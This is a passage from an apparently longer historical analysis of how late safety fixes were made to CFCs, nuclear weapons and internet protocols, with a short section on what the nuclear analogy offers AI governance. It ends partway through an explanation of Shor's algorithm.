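The Montreal Protocol's original target of halving CFC production would only have slowed the build-up of chlorine. The Protocol came into force in 1989, and in London in 1990 its members agreed to end CFC production by 2000. In Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the date for industrial countries forward to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010. The members could speed up the schedule for a chemical already on the list without having each parliament ratify the change, so the weak first agreement did not hold up the later ones. David Collingridge would have called the first agreement a corrigible decision, meaning one that is easy to correct later.

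The substitutes for CFCs also needed correcting. Industry first moved to hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which damage ozone less, and then to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't damage it but are powerful greenhouse gases. In the Kigali Amendment of 2016, governments agreed to cut HFCs too. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that this will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023, according to *Kigali Amendment* (2026), a briefing by the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty.

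### Results

CFC production exceeded a million tonnes a year in the late 1980s and has since fallen almost to zero, apart from exempted uses. The Ozone Secretariat puts the phase-out of all ozone-depleting substances at 99.5 per cent. The atmosphere is recovering much more slowly. The amount of these substances in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and has since fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

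The latest full assessment, from 2022, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The Antarctic date is only approximate, and a November 2026 news report, The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), puts the hole's recovery in the 2070s. The executive summary of the 2026 assessment is out, and the full report is due at the end of the year, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

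The size of the hole in a single year is weak evidence of the trend. In its September bulletin, WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, with an average area of 9.6 million square miles. NOAA (2026) attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex. Paul Newman, who long led NASA's ozone research, estimates that the same weather would have produced a hole 1 to 2 million square miles larger with the chlorine and bromine levels of 2000.

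In *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* (2009), Newman and colleagues simulated a world in which production of ozone-depleting substances grew by 3 per cent a year without limits. They compared it with simulations of the regulated world and of a world with chlorine held at its 1960 level. In their computer model of the atmosphere, chemistry, sunlight and winds affect one another, so a loss of ozone cools the stratosphere and changes its circulation.

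In the simulated world without regulation, 17 per cent of the ozone present in 1980 was gone by 2020 and 67 per cent by 2065. The global average fell below 220 Dobson units, the threshold that defines the Antarctic ozone hole, around 2040. In the 2050s the lower stratosphere over the tropics became cold enough for the chemical reactions that destroy ozone over the poles, and the ozone there collapsed within about five years. The radiation that causes sunburn more than doubled in northern summers by 2060.

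The assumption of steady growth is questionable. CFC output was roughly flat from 1974 to 1987, partly because of the aerosol bans, and some countries would surely have acted as the damage grew. The simulation is better treated as an estimate of what unlimited CFC use would have done than as a forecast of what people would have allowed.

### The CFC-11 emissions

The treaty's hardest test of enforcement came after production had officially ended. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the concentration of CFC-11 had fallen only half as fast since 2012 as in the previous decade. They knew how quickly the atmosphere removes the gas and calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, even though governments were reporting almost no production. The gap in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also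 widened, which placed the source in the north, and air samples from Hawaii pointed to eastern Asia.

Two investigations then narrowed the search. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted Chinese foam makers, and 18 companies said they used CFC-11, mainly because it was cheap. Matthew Rigby and colleagues (2019) traced the winds back from each spike in measurements at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. They found that emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mostly from the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This rise accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase.

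Chinese authorities inspected foam factories and shut down illegal production. By 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their 2008 to 2012 level. This was about seven years after the illegal emissions began, and for five or six of those years nobody outside the trade seems to have known about them. The damage to the ozone layer was small because the emissions stopped soon after they were discovered.

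Official reporting had missed the violation, and the two stations that located it happened to be downwind. Much of the world has no such stations. The treaty's members discussed new ones at a meeting in Kigali in November 2026 but, according to the Ozone Secretariat, could not agree on the arrangements and took no decision. The existing network is losing capacity, as WMO warned in Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). Measured emissions of HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, also do not match the reported ones. Governments have so far asked for more analysis and voluntary data sharing.

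Some of the remaining emissions are legal. The Protocol exempts CFCs and related substances that factories use as feedstock (raw material for other chemicals), because its drafters assumed that only 0.5 per cent would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) describe this exemption in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* and conclude that industrial emissions are slowing the ozone layer's recovery.

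### Why the phase-out worked

A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. Accounts of the Protocol's success usually begin with this concentration, which helped governments bargain and check the results. Once DuPont expected to sell the substitutes, it also had a reason to want strict rules for its competitors as well. But the same concentration had helped the industry resist regulation for more than a decade, and in the CFC-11 episode, small workshops took up production after the large companies had left.

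The availability of substitutes only partly explains the phase-out of CFCs. Spray cans had ready alternatives in the 1970s, and governments restricted CFCs there first. For refrigerators and car air conditioners, the main replacement, HFC-134a, reached the market only in the early 1990s, after the treaty had guaranteed demand for it. Chemists already knew of candidate compounds, which considerably shortened the development work.

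Members of the treaty had to stop buying CFCs from countries outside it, and later to stop selling to them, so staying out meant losing suppliers and customers. Every country eventually joined, but it is difficult to tell how much these trade penalties contributed. The penalties gave no protection against illegal factories inside a member country.

There is better evidence for the fund that pays for developing countries to convert to other chemicals. China and India declined to sign the treaty in 1987, but both joined within two years of the 1990 London meeting that set up the fund. The fund's future is less secure. Governments agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, including $335 million in unspent money carried over. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) gives a figure of $965 million for the previous three years.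 The treaty's technical panel had estimated that at least $1.23 billion was needed, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*.

The ability to measure CFCs in the air mattered most for enforcement. CFCs have no significant natural source and mix throughout the atmosphere, so a few good instruments can detect cheating anywhere on Earth, though finding the factory responsible requires stations nearby.

### Whether this was an early fix

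The ozone case was a late fix by the definition used here, although a sceptic could say it shows the value of foresight, not of late fixes, because Molina and Rowland published eleven years before anyone reported the hole. When they published in 1974, CFCs had been on sale for over forty years, and hundreds of millions of refrigerators and spray cans contained them.

The sceptic is right that earlier work made the quick response after 1985 possible. By then chemists understood the basic reactions, several countries had banned a major use of CFCs, companies had tested substitutes and diplomats were negotiating. If this work had begun only with Farman's paper and taken the same 13 years from warning to treaty, the first limits would have come in 1998. The early theory was wrong about where and how fast ozone would disappear, but it identified the right remedy, which was to stop emitting the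 gases.

Luck played a part too. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, pointed out in his Nobel lecture that industry might have developed bromine compounds instead of CFCs. Bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than the chlorine in CFCs. He believed an unprepared world would then have faced a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in all seasons during the 1970s.

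### How long the fix took

| Quantity | CFCs |
|---|---|
| D, noticing | About 44 years, from the first sales around 1930 to the 1974 paper |
| A, agreeing | 13 years to the first international limits in 1987; 16 to an agreed end of production in 1990 |
| B, building | Roughly 3 to 8 years after 1987 for the main substitutes, overlapping with their introduction |
| S, spreading | 9 years after 1987 in industrial countries, 23 in developing ones |
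| H, time available | Uncertain; probably more than a century from 1930 |

About 80 years passed between the first sales of CFCs and the end of legal production in developing countries. The estimate for H rests on the simulation by Newman and colleagues, in which the tropical ozone collapses in the 2050s. A ban would have had to come well before then to be useful, because the chlorine already in the air would have gone on destroying ozone for decades. Although the phase-out succeeded, it came too late to prevent the skin cancers and cataracts that the thinner ozone layer has already caused.

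## Nuclear weapons: locks, treaties and inspections added after 1945

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and used two more to destroy Japanese cities in August. The danger was obvious immediately, whereas the harm from CFCs went unnoticed for more than forty years. Afterwards, diplomats tried to stop the weapons from spreading between countries, first with a plan for international ownership and later with a treaty and inspections. Separately, engineers added locks and safety devices to the bombs to prevent accidental or unauthorised explosions.

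### The Acheson–Lilienthal report

Some scientists had raised the problem before the bomb existed. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and start negotiating. That September, two senior American science administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, advised that other countries could catch up within four years.

In January 1946 the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, which passed the work to five consultants. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company, and J. Robert Oppenheimer was the physicist among them. The consultants first tried to design a system of inspection, but concluded in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) that inspection alone could not keep countries from building bombs. A country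 that wants nuclear power needs much the same mines and plants as one that wants bombs. If every country runs its own plants and has only promised not to build bombs, inspectors have to judge its intentions.

Inspection also faced severe practical difficulties. A single plant for separating uranium by diffusion would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check on people as well as instruments. Good scientists would not want such a job. Inspectors who did no research could not look for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

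The consultants therefore proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority control the world's uranium and thorium, and own and run every plant that could make bomb material. This was feasible because uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. Inspection would become much simpler, because anyone else running such a plant would be breaking the rules, whatever its purpose. The Authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that if one country seized those on its soil, the others would have a clear warning and plants of their own. In terms of the timing condition, the plan would have shortened D, the time needed to notice a violation, and left other countries time to respond.

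As part of the plan, the Authority would supply national power stations with "denatured" material that nobody could use in a bomb. Physicists then thought this was possible, but it turned out not to be.

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present an American plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch kept the Authority but added punishment that no country could veto. Andrei Gromyko presented a Soviet plan five days later.

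| Dispute | Baruch's plan | Gromyko's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence | Controls first; the United States gives up its bombs once the controls work | Ban first; owners destroy all bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Inspection | The Authority has free access and starts with a survey of uranium and thorium | A committee under the Security Council checks that countries keep the agreement |
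| Veto | No veto for violators | The veto stays, and each country sets its own penalties |

The order of the steps was the hardest of the three issues to settle. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) points out that the American order gave the United States a hidden veto, because the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium resources at the start, while the United States gave up little and could still walk away. Truman's Secretary of Commerce, Henry Wallace, complained that Washington was asking the Russians to show their only two cards before it decided whether to play. Gromyko's order had the opposite fault, since the Americans would have had to disarm before anyone could check on the Soviet Union. The consultants had seen that the order might decide whether other countries accepted the plan, but they left it to the negotiators. They also assured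 American readers that the United States would still be ahead if the plan collapsed during the transition, a good argument in Washington that also gave Moscow a reason to refuse.

Inspection was also a problem because any system open enough to reassure the Americans would have shown them Soviet secrets they could use in a war. The Soviet position shifted a little during the autumn, according to documents from Stalin's files described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. In October, the physicist Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn warned that his country appeared to oppose verification altogether. On 9 November, Stalin approved a proposal for special inspection bodies that would work within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

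Baruch spent much of his effort on the veto, which was probably the least important issue. If a great power broke the treaty, the only real sanction would be the threat of war, which other countries could make whatever the Security Council decided. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann made this criticism. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates who applauded the speech were privately calling the veto clause "unrealistic".

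On 30 December 1946 the Commission adopted a report containing the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss 1946, *1946*, reporting for the New York Herald Tribune). The Soviet veto in the Security Council then stopped the plan.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. A better draft of the plan would probably have failed too. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Many American officials saw no need to hurry, because they expected their monopoly to last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked both the precision industry and the high-grade uranium.

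The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the American test, and surprised most American intelligence and military planners. Spies had helped, and so had a published American history of the bomb project. The Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies of it in translation. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* argues that too much secrecy may also have sped up the arms race. When papers on fission became scarce in an American physics journal during the war, Soviet physicists inferred that the weapon was feasible. The American stockpile grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

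### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Iraq's hidden programme

Britain tested a bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), signed from 1968 and in force from March 1970, aimed for less than the plans of 1946. The five countries that had already tested bombs kept them and promised to negotiate about disarmament. All other members promised not to acquire any, and in return could use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes under inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Countries would own their plants and inspectors would check them, the arrangement the consultants of 1946 had rejected.

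Under the standard safeguards agreement of 1972, a country declares its nuclear material and the IAEA verifies that none goes missing. As expected, this left undeclared work hard to detect, because inspectors could visit only certain points in declared facilities and learned little about anything else. Iraq, a member of the treaty, ran part of a secret weapons programme in buildings next to the ones inspectors were visiting (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010, *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*). The IAEA found out only in 1991, after Iraq had lost the Gulf War and had to admit inspectors with much wider powers. Even then, Iraq denied any weapons work until the seventh inspection, in mid-October, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

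The IAEA made some changes quickly, such as asking countries from 1992 to submit the designs of new facilities earlier. Wider access for inspectors required a new legal agreement, the Additional Protocol. The IAEA's board approved the text in May 1997, after several years of studies, field trials and consultation. Where the Protocol applies, inspectors get information about a country's whole nuclear industry and can enter every building on a nuclear site. They can also collect environmental samples elsewhere and test them for traces of nuclear material.

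Rosenthal and colleagues credit the agreement to American leadership and favourable circumstances. Iraq's defeat had left it unable to influence the talks, and the nuclear powers agreed to accept parts of the Protocol themselves. Governments that worried about the cost to industry won concessions. For example, countries report their exports of specialised nuclear equipment, but the IAEA does not check these reports systematically, and countries do not have to report exports of ordinary industrial goods that could also serve a weapons programme.

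The Protocol is voluntary and has spread slowly. The IAEA's board had approved 46 protocols by December 1999. By June 2025, protocols were in force in 144 of the 191 states with any safeguards agreement, according to the IAEA. Inspection also depends on continued cooperation. In November 2025, the agency's head reported that inspectors had returned to many of the Iranian facilities left undamaged by the military attacks in June, but full inspection had not resumed. The IAEA called for more engagement (IAEA, 2025).

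India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT and all built weapons. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. But Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, counts only ten countries that have ever had nuclear weapons of their own, one of which, South Africa, dismantled its arsenal. That is far fewer than Kennedy feared. His figure was a worried guess, though, and some countries went without the bomb because an ally protected them or they had no use for one.

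The treaty did much less to restrain the countries that already had weapons. Independent estimates put the world total at about 70,000 warheads at its peak in 1986 and at roughly 12,000 today, most of them American or Russian. New START, the last treaty limiting those two arsenals, allowed each side 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. Russia suspended its part in the treaty's inspections and data exchanges in 2023, and New START expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor. In September 2025 Russia had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but there would have been no inspections to verify compliance.

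### Accidents with hydrogen bombs

The second late fix came after the United States had removed an earlier safeguard. With the earliest American bombs, the crew kept the nuclear core separate and inserted it during the flight, so a crash on take-off could not cause a nuclear explosion. From the late 1950s, the United States replaced these bombs with weapons that had the core sealed inside, because the sealed weapons could be made ready for use faster. Around the same time, the Air Force began keeping some bombers in the air with hydrogen bombs on board, so that a surprise attack could not destroy all its bombers on the ground.

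On 24 January 1961 one of these B-52s broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and three of its crew died. The break-up pulled out the rods that kept one of its two bombs safe. The bomb's parachute opened and most of the steps towards detonation took place, as if the crew had dropped it on purpose. Parker Jones, an engineer at the Sandia weapons laboratory, reviewed the case in 1969 and concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. The second bomb hit a muddy field at high speed, and the recovery crews never found all of its uranium.

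Five years later, in January 1966, a B-52 collided with its refuelling tanker above the Spanish village of Palomares. Three of the bomber's four bombs fell on land. The conventional explosives in two of them went off and scattered plutonium over fields and houses. The fourth fell into the Mediterranean, and the US Navy took almost three months to recover it. In January 1968 another B-52 caught fire and crashed on the sea ice near Thule in Greenland, and the conventional explosives in all four of its bombs detonated. The Air Force then stopped flying nuclear weapons on routine airborne alert.

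Palomares and Thule involved a different danger from Goldsboro. A nuclear weapon contains ordinary explosives that squeeze the core from all sides at once. A crash or a bullet is likely to set them off at one point and squeeze the core unevenly. A weapon is one-point safe if such a detonation has less than a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT. American designers had worked on this since the 1950s, and there was no nuclear explosion at Palomares or Thule. But one-point safety does not stop the explosives from scattering plutonium. It also gives no protection if an electrical fault fires all the detonators together, as the bomb's firing system would, which is what Jones feared at Goldsboro.

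### Coded locks and electrical safety

Neither measure would stop someone from deliberately setting off a bomb. At the end of 1960, members of a congressional committee toured bases in Europe and saw American nuclear bombs loaded on allied fighter planes, guarded by a lone American sentry. A pilot, a rebellious unit or a new government in the host country might have taken one. Engineers at Sandia already had a device that could help, and in June 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for the American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO forces on land.

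The lock, called a permissive action link, interrupts the weapon's arming circuits until someone enters the right code. The United States keeps the codes apart from the weapons, and the people who hold the codes release them only with presidential authority. The first locks used short numerical codes. Later locks use longer codes, disable the weapon after several wrong attempts, and are built so deep inside it that a thief would have to take the weapon apart to bypass them.

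For the electrical danger, the Pentagon set a standard in 1968. In an accident such as a crash or a fire, the chance of a nuclear explosion had to be below one in a million. Sandia's engineers developed a design in the early 1970s that could meet it:

1. A barrier surrounds the parts that fire the detonators, so that stray electricity cannot reach them.
2. Power can enter only through "strong links", switches that close when they receive a long, specific signal that an accident is very unlikely to imitate.
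3. "Weak links" inside the barrier, such as capacitors that fail when heated, break the circuit in a fire before the strong links or the barrier can give way.

The first bomb with this design entered service in 1977, but older weapons without it stayed in service for many years. In 1974 a senior Sandia official had formally warned the government that it should refit or retire several older types. One was the B28, the model that fell at Palomares and Thule, and the Air Force kept it until about 1991. When a panel of scientists led by physicist Sidney Drell reviewed the stockpile for Congress in 1990, only slightly more than half of the weapons had the new electrical design.

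Coded locks spread slowly too. Some short-range weapons still had none in the mid-1970s, and the US Air Force was adding them to its bombs well into the 1980s. The Navy never put coded locks in its submarine missiles. Britain's air-dropped bombs needed only a simple key, like one for a bicycle lock, until the last of them left service in 1998.

### "Always" against "never"

The delay had a military reason as well as a financial one. Commanders want a nuclear weapon to always work when the president orders its use and never work otherwise. Every device that prevents accidental or unauthorized use adds a way for the weapon to fail when it is needed. A locked weapon can't be used if the only people with the code have died in the first attack, and a strong link that jams stops the warhead from detonating. Officers who expected to have minutes to respond to a Soviet strike cared more about weapons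 working when ordered, while safety engineers cared more about preventing accidents and unauthorized use. The engineers did not control the budget, and refitting an old bomb competed for money with building a new one.

The best-known story about this conflict is disputed. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the 1970s, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had set the missiles' unlock code to eight zeros. He said that crews followed a launch checklist that included checking that the dials showed only zeros, and that this went on until 1977 because commanders feared a real code would delay a launch. The Air Force told Congress in 2014 that no Minuteman had ever used a code of eight zeros for unlocking or launch. Blair stood by his account, and no public document settles the matter. If he was right, crews would still have needed a valid launch order and the cooperation of a second crew, but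 the lock would not have added the protection that politicians in Washington believed it did.

### The delays

The dates for the locks and the electrical design are approximate, because both spread weapon by weapon.

| Quantity | International control | Coded locks | Electrical safety design |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, noticing | None for the bomb itself; about 19 years for the gap in inspections (1972 to 1991) | About 6 years, from the first American weapons in Europe to the tour of 1960 | A few years, from the sealed weapons to Goldsboro in 1961 |
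| A, agreeing | 23 years to the text of the NPT; 6 to the Additional Protocol | About 18 months | 7 years, to the standard of 1968 |
| B, building | About 4 years to the standard safeguards agreement | Mostly done before the order of 1962 | 9 years, to the first bomb in 1977 |
| S, spreading | Unfinished; 144 states had the Protocol in force after 28 years | More than 20 years | More than 13 years; about half the stockpile by 1990 |
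| H, time available | 4 years to prevent a second nuclear power; unknown for preventing a nuclear war | Unknown | Unknown |

International control failed at its original aim because the Soviet Union built its own bomb only four years after the United States. The plans of 1946 then no longer had a purpose, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) could succeed later only because it had a different aim and more time to achieve it. Agreement on the locks came much faster because the United States was fixing its own weapons and Kennedy didn't need Moscow's consent. But by the mid-1960s the United States had some 30,000 warheads, and engineers could refit a warhead only after it was taken out of service.

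### Why there has been no nuclear war

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Vermeer lists this among the clear successes of nuclear governance. Others, including Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, have attributed much of it to luck.

The record alone is not enough to decide between them. If each year carries the same independent chance *p* of nuclear war, the chance of having none in the 77 years since the first Soviet test is (1 − *p*)⁷⁷. That is 93 per cent for a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, 46 per cent for a risk of 1 per cent, and 21 per cent for a risk of 2 per cent. For a yearly risk of 4 per cent, it is only about one in 25. The absence of nuclear war is therefore evidence against the highest estimates, but the same record would be fairly likely even if the yearly risk were far too high. There is also a survivorship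 bias, because few historians would be left to study the record after a full-scale nuclear war.

The same reasoning applies to accidents. The Pentagon has published a list of 32 serious accidents with American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. That record is reassuring, but it would not be very surprising even if the true risk were several per cent per accident. In some of the early accidents, the core was not in the bomb, so a nuclear explosion was impossible. The record is therefore too small to confirm the one-in-a-million standard, and confidence in it has to come from the design and its testing.

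Near misses are more informative, though people interpret them differently. An optimist can say that bombs have several safety devices precisely because some may fail, and that one of them held at Goldsboro. Jones would reply that a short circuit could easily have bypassed that last switch as the plane broke up.

Locks and treaties played no part in the most dangerous known moments. During the Cuban missile crisis, American crews tried to force a Soviet submarine to the surface without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts its captain wanted to fire, and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Coded locks stop only people who lack authority to use the weapons, so they cannot help when those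 with authority are frightened or misinformed.

The controls added after 1945 have probably kept the number of nuclear powers down, and they have made accidents and theft less dangerous. The absence of nuclear war is only weak evidence that they work, because fear of retaliation, good judgement by a few officers and luck could each explain much of the same record.

### The nuclear analogy in AI research

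Many proposals for international AI rules borrow from this history, most often by calling for an "IAEA for AI". In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case. They cover the early years of nuclear technology, security strategy, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Hatz found that the comparison is useful even where the technologies differ. It provides concepts such as deterrence, examples of approaches that failed, and precedents that make ambitious proposals easier to discuss because governments once took similar ones seriously. Her selection probably favours this conclusion, since she left out works that made no recommendations for AI, and people who find the analogy useless have less reason to base recommendations on it.

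The works she reviewed also list many differences between AI and nuclear weapons. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled the early nuclear programmes. Software is harder to count than uranium, and no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger. Several authors suggest that advanced chips could play the role of uranium, because AI developers need them and they are physical objects from a few suppliers. These authors concede that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and that a trained model which anyone can copy has no nuclear equivalent.

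The philosopher Toby Ord, whose work Hatz covers, studied how Soviet spies got into the wartime bomb project despite its heavy security. He warns that a leading AI developer could not leave safety work until just before it builds a very powerful system, because its main ideas would leak, rivals would be close behind, and it would have little time left for that work.

AI may also be harder to limit by treaty than nuclear weapons. Once a country can be sure of striking back after an attack, more warheads add little to its security, so it can accept a limit without losing much. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which better AI would stop being worth having.

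## Internet security and the replacement of today's encryption

The United States could order locks for all its bombs because it owned them, but no company or government can make all of the internet's more than 75,000 separately run networks install a repair. Engineers have been trying since 2011 to get those networks to check the routes that traffic takes, and they are still far from finished. They began replacing encryption vulnerable to quantum computers long before a computer able to break it existed, but in late 2026, discoveries by AI companies forced them to hurry.

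### Why the early internet trusted its users

The internet grew out of ARPANET, a network that the US Defense Department started in 1969 to connect research computers. Most users worked at universities, laboratories and military sites, and many knew one another. In a 1988 paper, David Clark, one of the chief designers, ranked the goals behind the internet's protocols. The main goal was to join existing networks, and the second was to keep messages flowing when equipment failed. Keeping account of who used the network came last, and protection against dishonest users was not on the list. Identity checks would have been hard to add, since public-key cryptography dated only from the late 1970s and ran slowly on the computers of the time.

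Under the 1982 e-mail standard, the sending computer can give any address as the sender's, and the receiving computer has no way to check it. The Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which two engineers sketched on napkins in 1989, has a similar weakness in how it handles routes. Each network tells its neighbours which blocks of internet addresses it can reach, and they pass the information on, but the protocol doesn't check whether it is true.

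On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine. It got in by exploiting flaws in two common programs, guessing passwords, and using lists of computers that each machine admitted without a password. Morris had designed it to check whether a copy was already running but to install itself anyway one time in seven, and the accumulating copies brought machines to a halt. The usual estimate, which began as a guess, is that the worm infected 6,000 computers out of about 60,000. Programmers at several universities took it apart and posted repairs within about a day. Some sites that needed the repairs could not receive them because they had disconnected from the network.

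Within weeks the Defense Department's research agency funded a computer emergency response team at Carnegie Mellon University, so that people would know whom to call the next time. The team shortened the noticing and agreeing stages for later flaws. But engineers corrected the faults the worm had exploited in particular programs without changing the protocols, so anyone could still forge a sender or a route. Many computer owners were also slow to install fixes. In January 2003 the Slammer worm infected at least 75,000 servers, most of them within ten minutes, through a flaw that Microsoft had patched six months earlier.

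### Signed route records

A false route announced by one internet provider can divert traffic in many countries. In February 2008 Pakistan's government ordered internet providers to block YouTube. Pakistan Telecom did so by announcing a route to 256 of YouTube's addresses that led nowhere, and its provider in Hong Kong passed the announcement on to other networks. YouTube was announcing the same addresses as part of a block of 1,024. Routers follow the route to the smaller block, so YouTube was unreachable in much of the world for about two hours.

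That was an accident, but thieves have used the same method. In 2018 they diverted traffic meant for Amazon's address-lookup servers, sent users of a cryptocurrency site to a fake copy, and stole about $150,000. In 1989 the researcher Steven Bellovin had already described attacks that use false routing information, and in 1997 a small Florida provider had disrupted much of the internet by announcing routes that were not its own.

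The main repair is the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), a system of signed records that state who may announce which addresses. It works in four steps:

1. One of the five regional registries that hand out internet addresses gives the holder of a block a digital certificate for it.
2. The holder signs a record naming the network that may announce the block, and the smallest piece of it that the network may announce separately.
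3. Other networks download these records and compare them with the announcements they receive.
4. A network that enforces the check rejects any announcement that contradicts a record. It still accepts routes that have no record, because rejecting them would cut off a large part of the internet.

A signed record for YouTube's address block would have exposed the Pakistani announcement at once, because it came from the wrong network. But RPKI does not check the rest of the route, so an attacker can still attract traffic by claiming to be a neighbour of the rightful network. A 2017 standard, BGPsec, requires every network along the path to sign the announcement, but hardly any networks use it. Signed records can also cause outages. In January 2024 an intruder got into Orange Spain's registry account, which had a weak password, and published false records. Other networks then rejected Orange's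 genuine routes, and many of its customers lost service for about three hours.

The internet's standards body set up a working group on secure routing in 2006, and most of the registries began issuing certificates in 2011. The share of IPv4 routes with a signed record passed half only in May 2024, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). IPv4 is the older and still the most common type of address. Those routes carried around 70 per cent of traffic, because large companies had signed first. Enforcement is further behind. Weitong Li and colleagues tested some 28,000 networks in 2023 and found that about 64 per cent had at least some protection from false routes, but only 12 per cent had full protection.

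### Why nobody wants to go first

RPKI spread slowly at first because early adopters paid the full cost of the work, and risked cutting off their own customers with a faulty record, for little protection. A signed record protects a route's owner only where other networks reject false routes, and rejecting them helps only where owners have signed. If a share *p* of routes have records, a share *q* of networks reject false routes, and the two are independent, RPKI protects *p* × *q* of the pairings between a route and a network that uses it. When both shares are 10 per cent, only 1 per cent of pairings are protected, and when both are 50 per cent, 25 per cent are.

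Internet traffic is more concentrated than network ownership, which helped. AT&T began rejecting false routes from its peers in 2019, and several other large carriers followed over the next two years. Thousands of smaller networks send their traffic through these carriers, so they gained some protection without doing anything. No authority could have ordered all 75,000 networks to reject false routes, but a few dozen firms could achieve much of the same effect by doing so themselves.

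Efforts to secure the Domain Name System have been less successful. The system translates a name such as example.com into a numerical address, and an attacker who forges the answer can send a visitor to the wrong machine. DNSSEC, which adds digital signatures to the answers, dates from 1997, but engineers had to redesign it and signed the top level of the system only in 2010. By 2025 roughly a third of users worldwide relied on servers that check the signatures, but only about one in twenty .com names had them. In Sweden and the Netherlands, where the national registries gave discounts for signed names, about half or more had signatures. The discounts gave the companies that sell names a reason to sign them before the practice was widespread.

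An easier fix also removed much of the urgency of adopting DNSSEC. After Dan Kaminsky found a fast way to forge DNS answers in 2008, software makers released a joint patch that made forgery much harder. Web encryption later caught many of the remaining forgeries, since a fake site normally cannot show a valid certificate. But this made security depend more on encryption, which has a weakness of its own.

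### Shor's algorithm and the search for a replacement

When a browser connects to a bank, a fast cipher scrambles the data with a secret key. The two computers don't already share a key, so they first need a public-key method to agree on one. Public-key methods also produce digital signatures, which show that a website or a software update is genuine. RSA, the best-known method, relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime factors of a very large number. Elliptic-curve methods rely on a related problem and need much shorter keys.

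In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor, then at Bell Labs, showed that a large quantum computer could solve both problems efficiently. To factor a number *N*, his algorithm takes a smaller number *a* that shares no factor with it and uses the remainders left after dividing *a*, *a*², *a*³ and so on by *N*. These remainders repeat every *r* steps. If *r* is even, the numbers *a*^(*r*/2) − 1 and *a*^(*r*/2) + 1 usually each share a factor with *N*.

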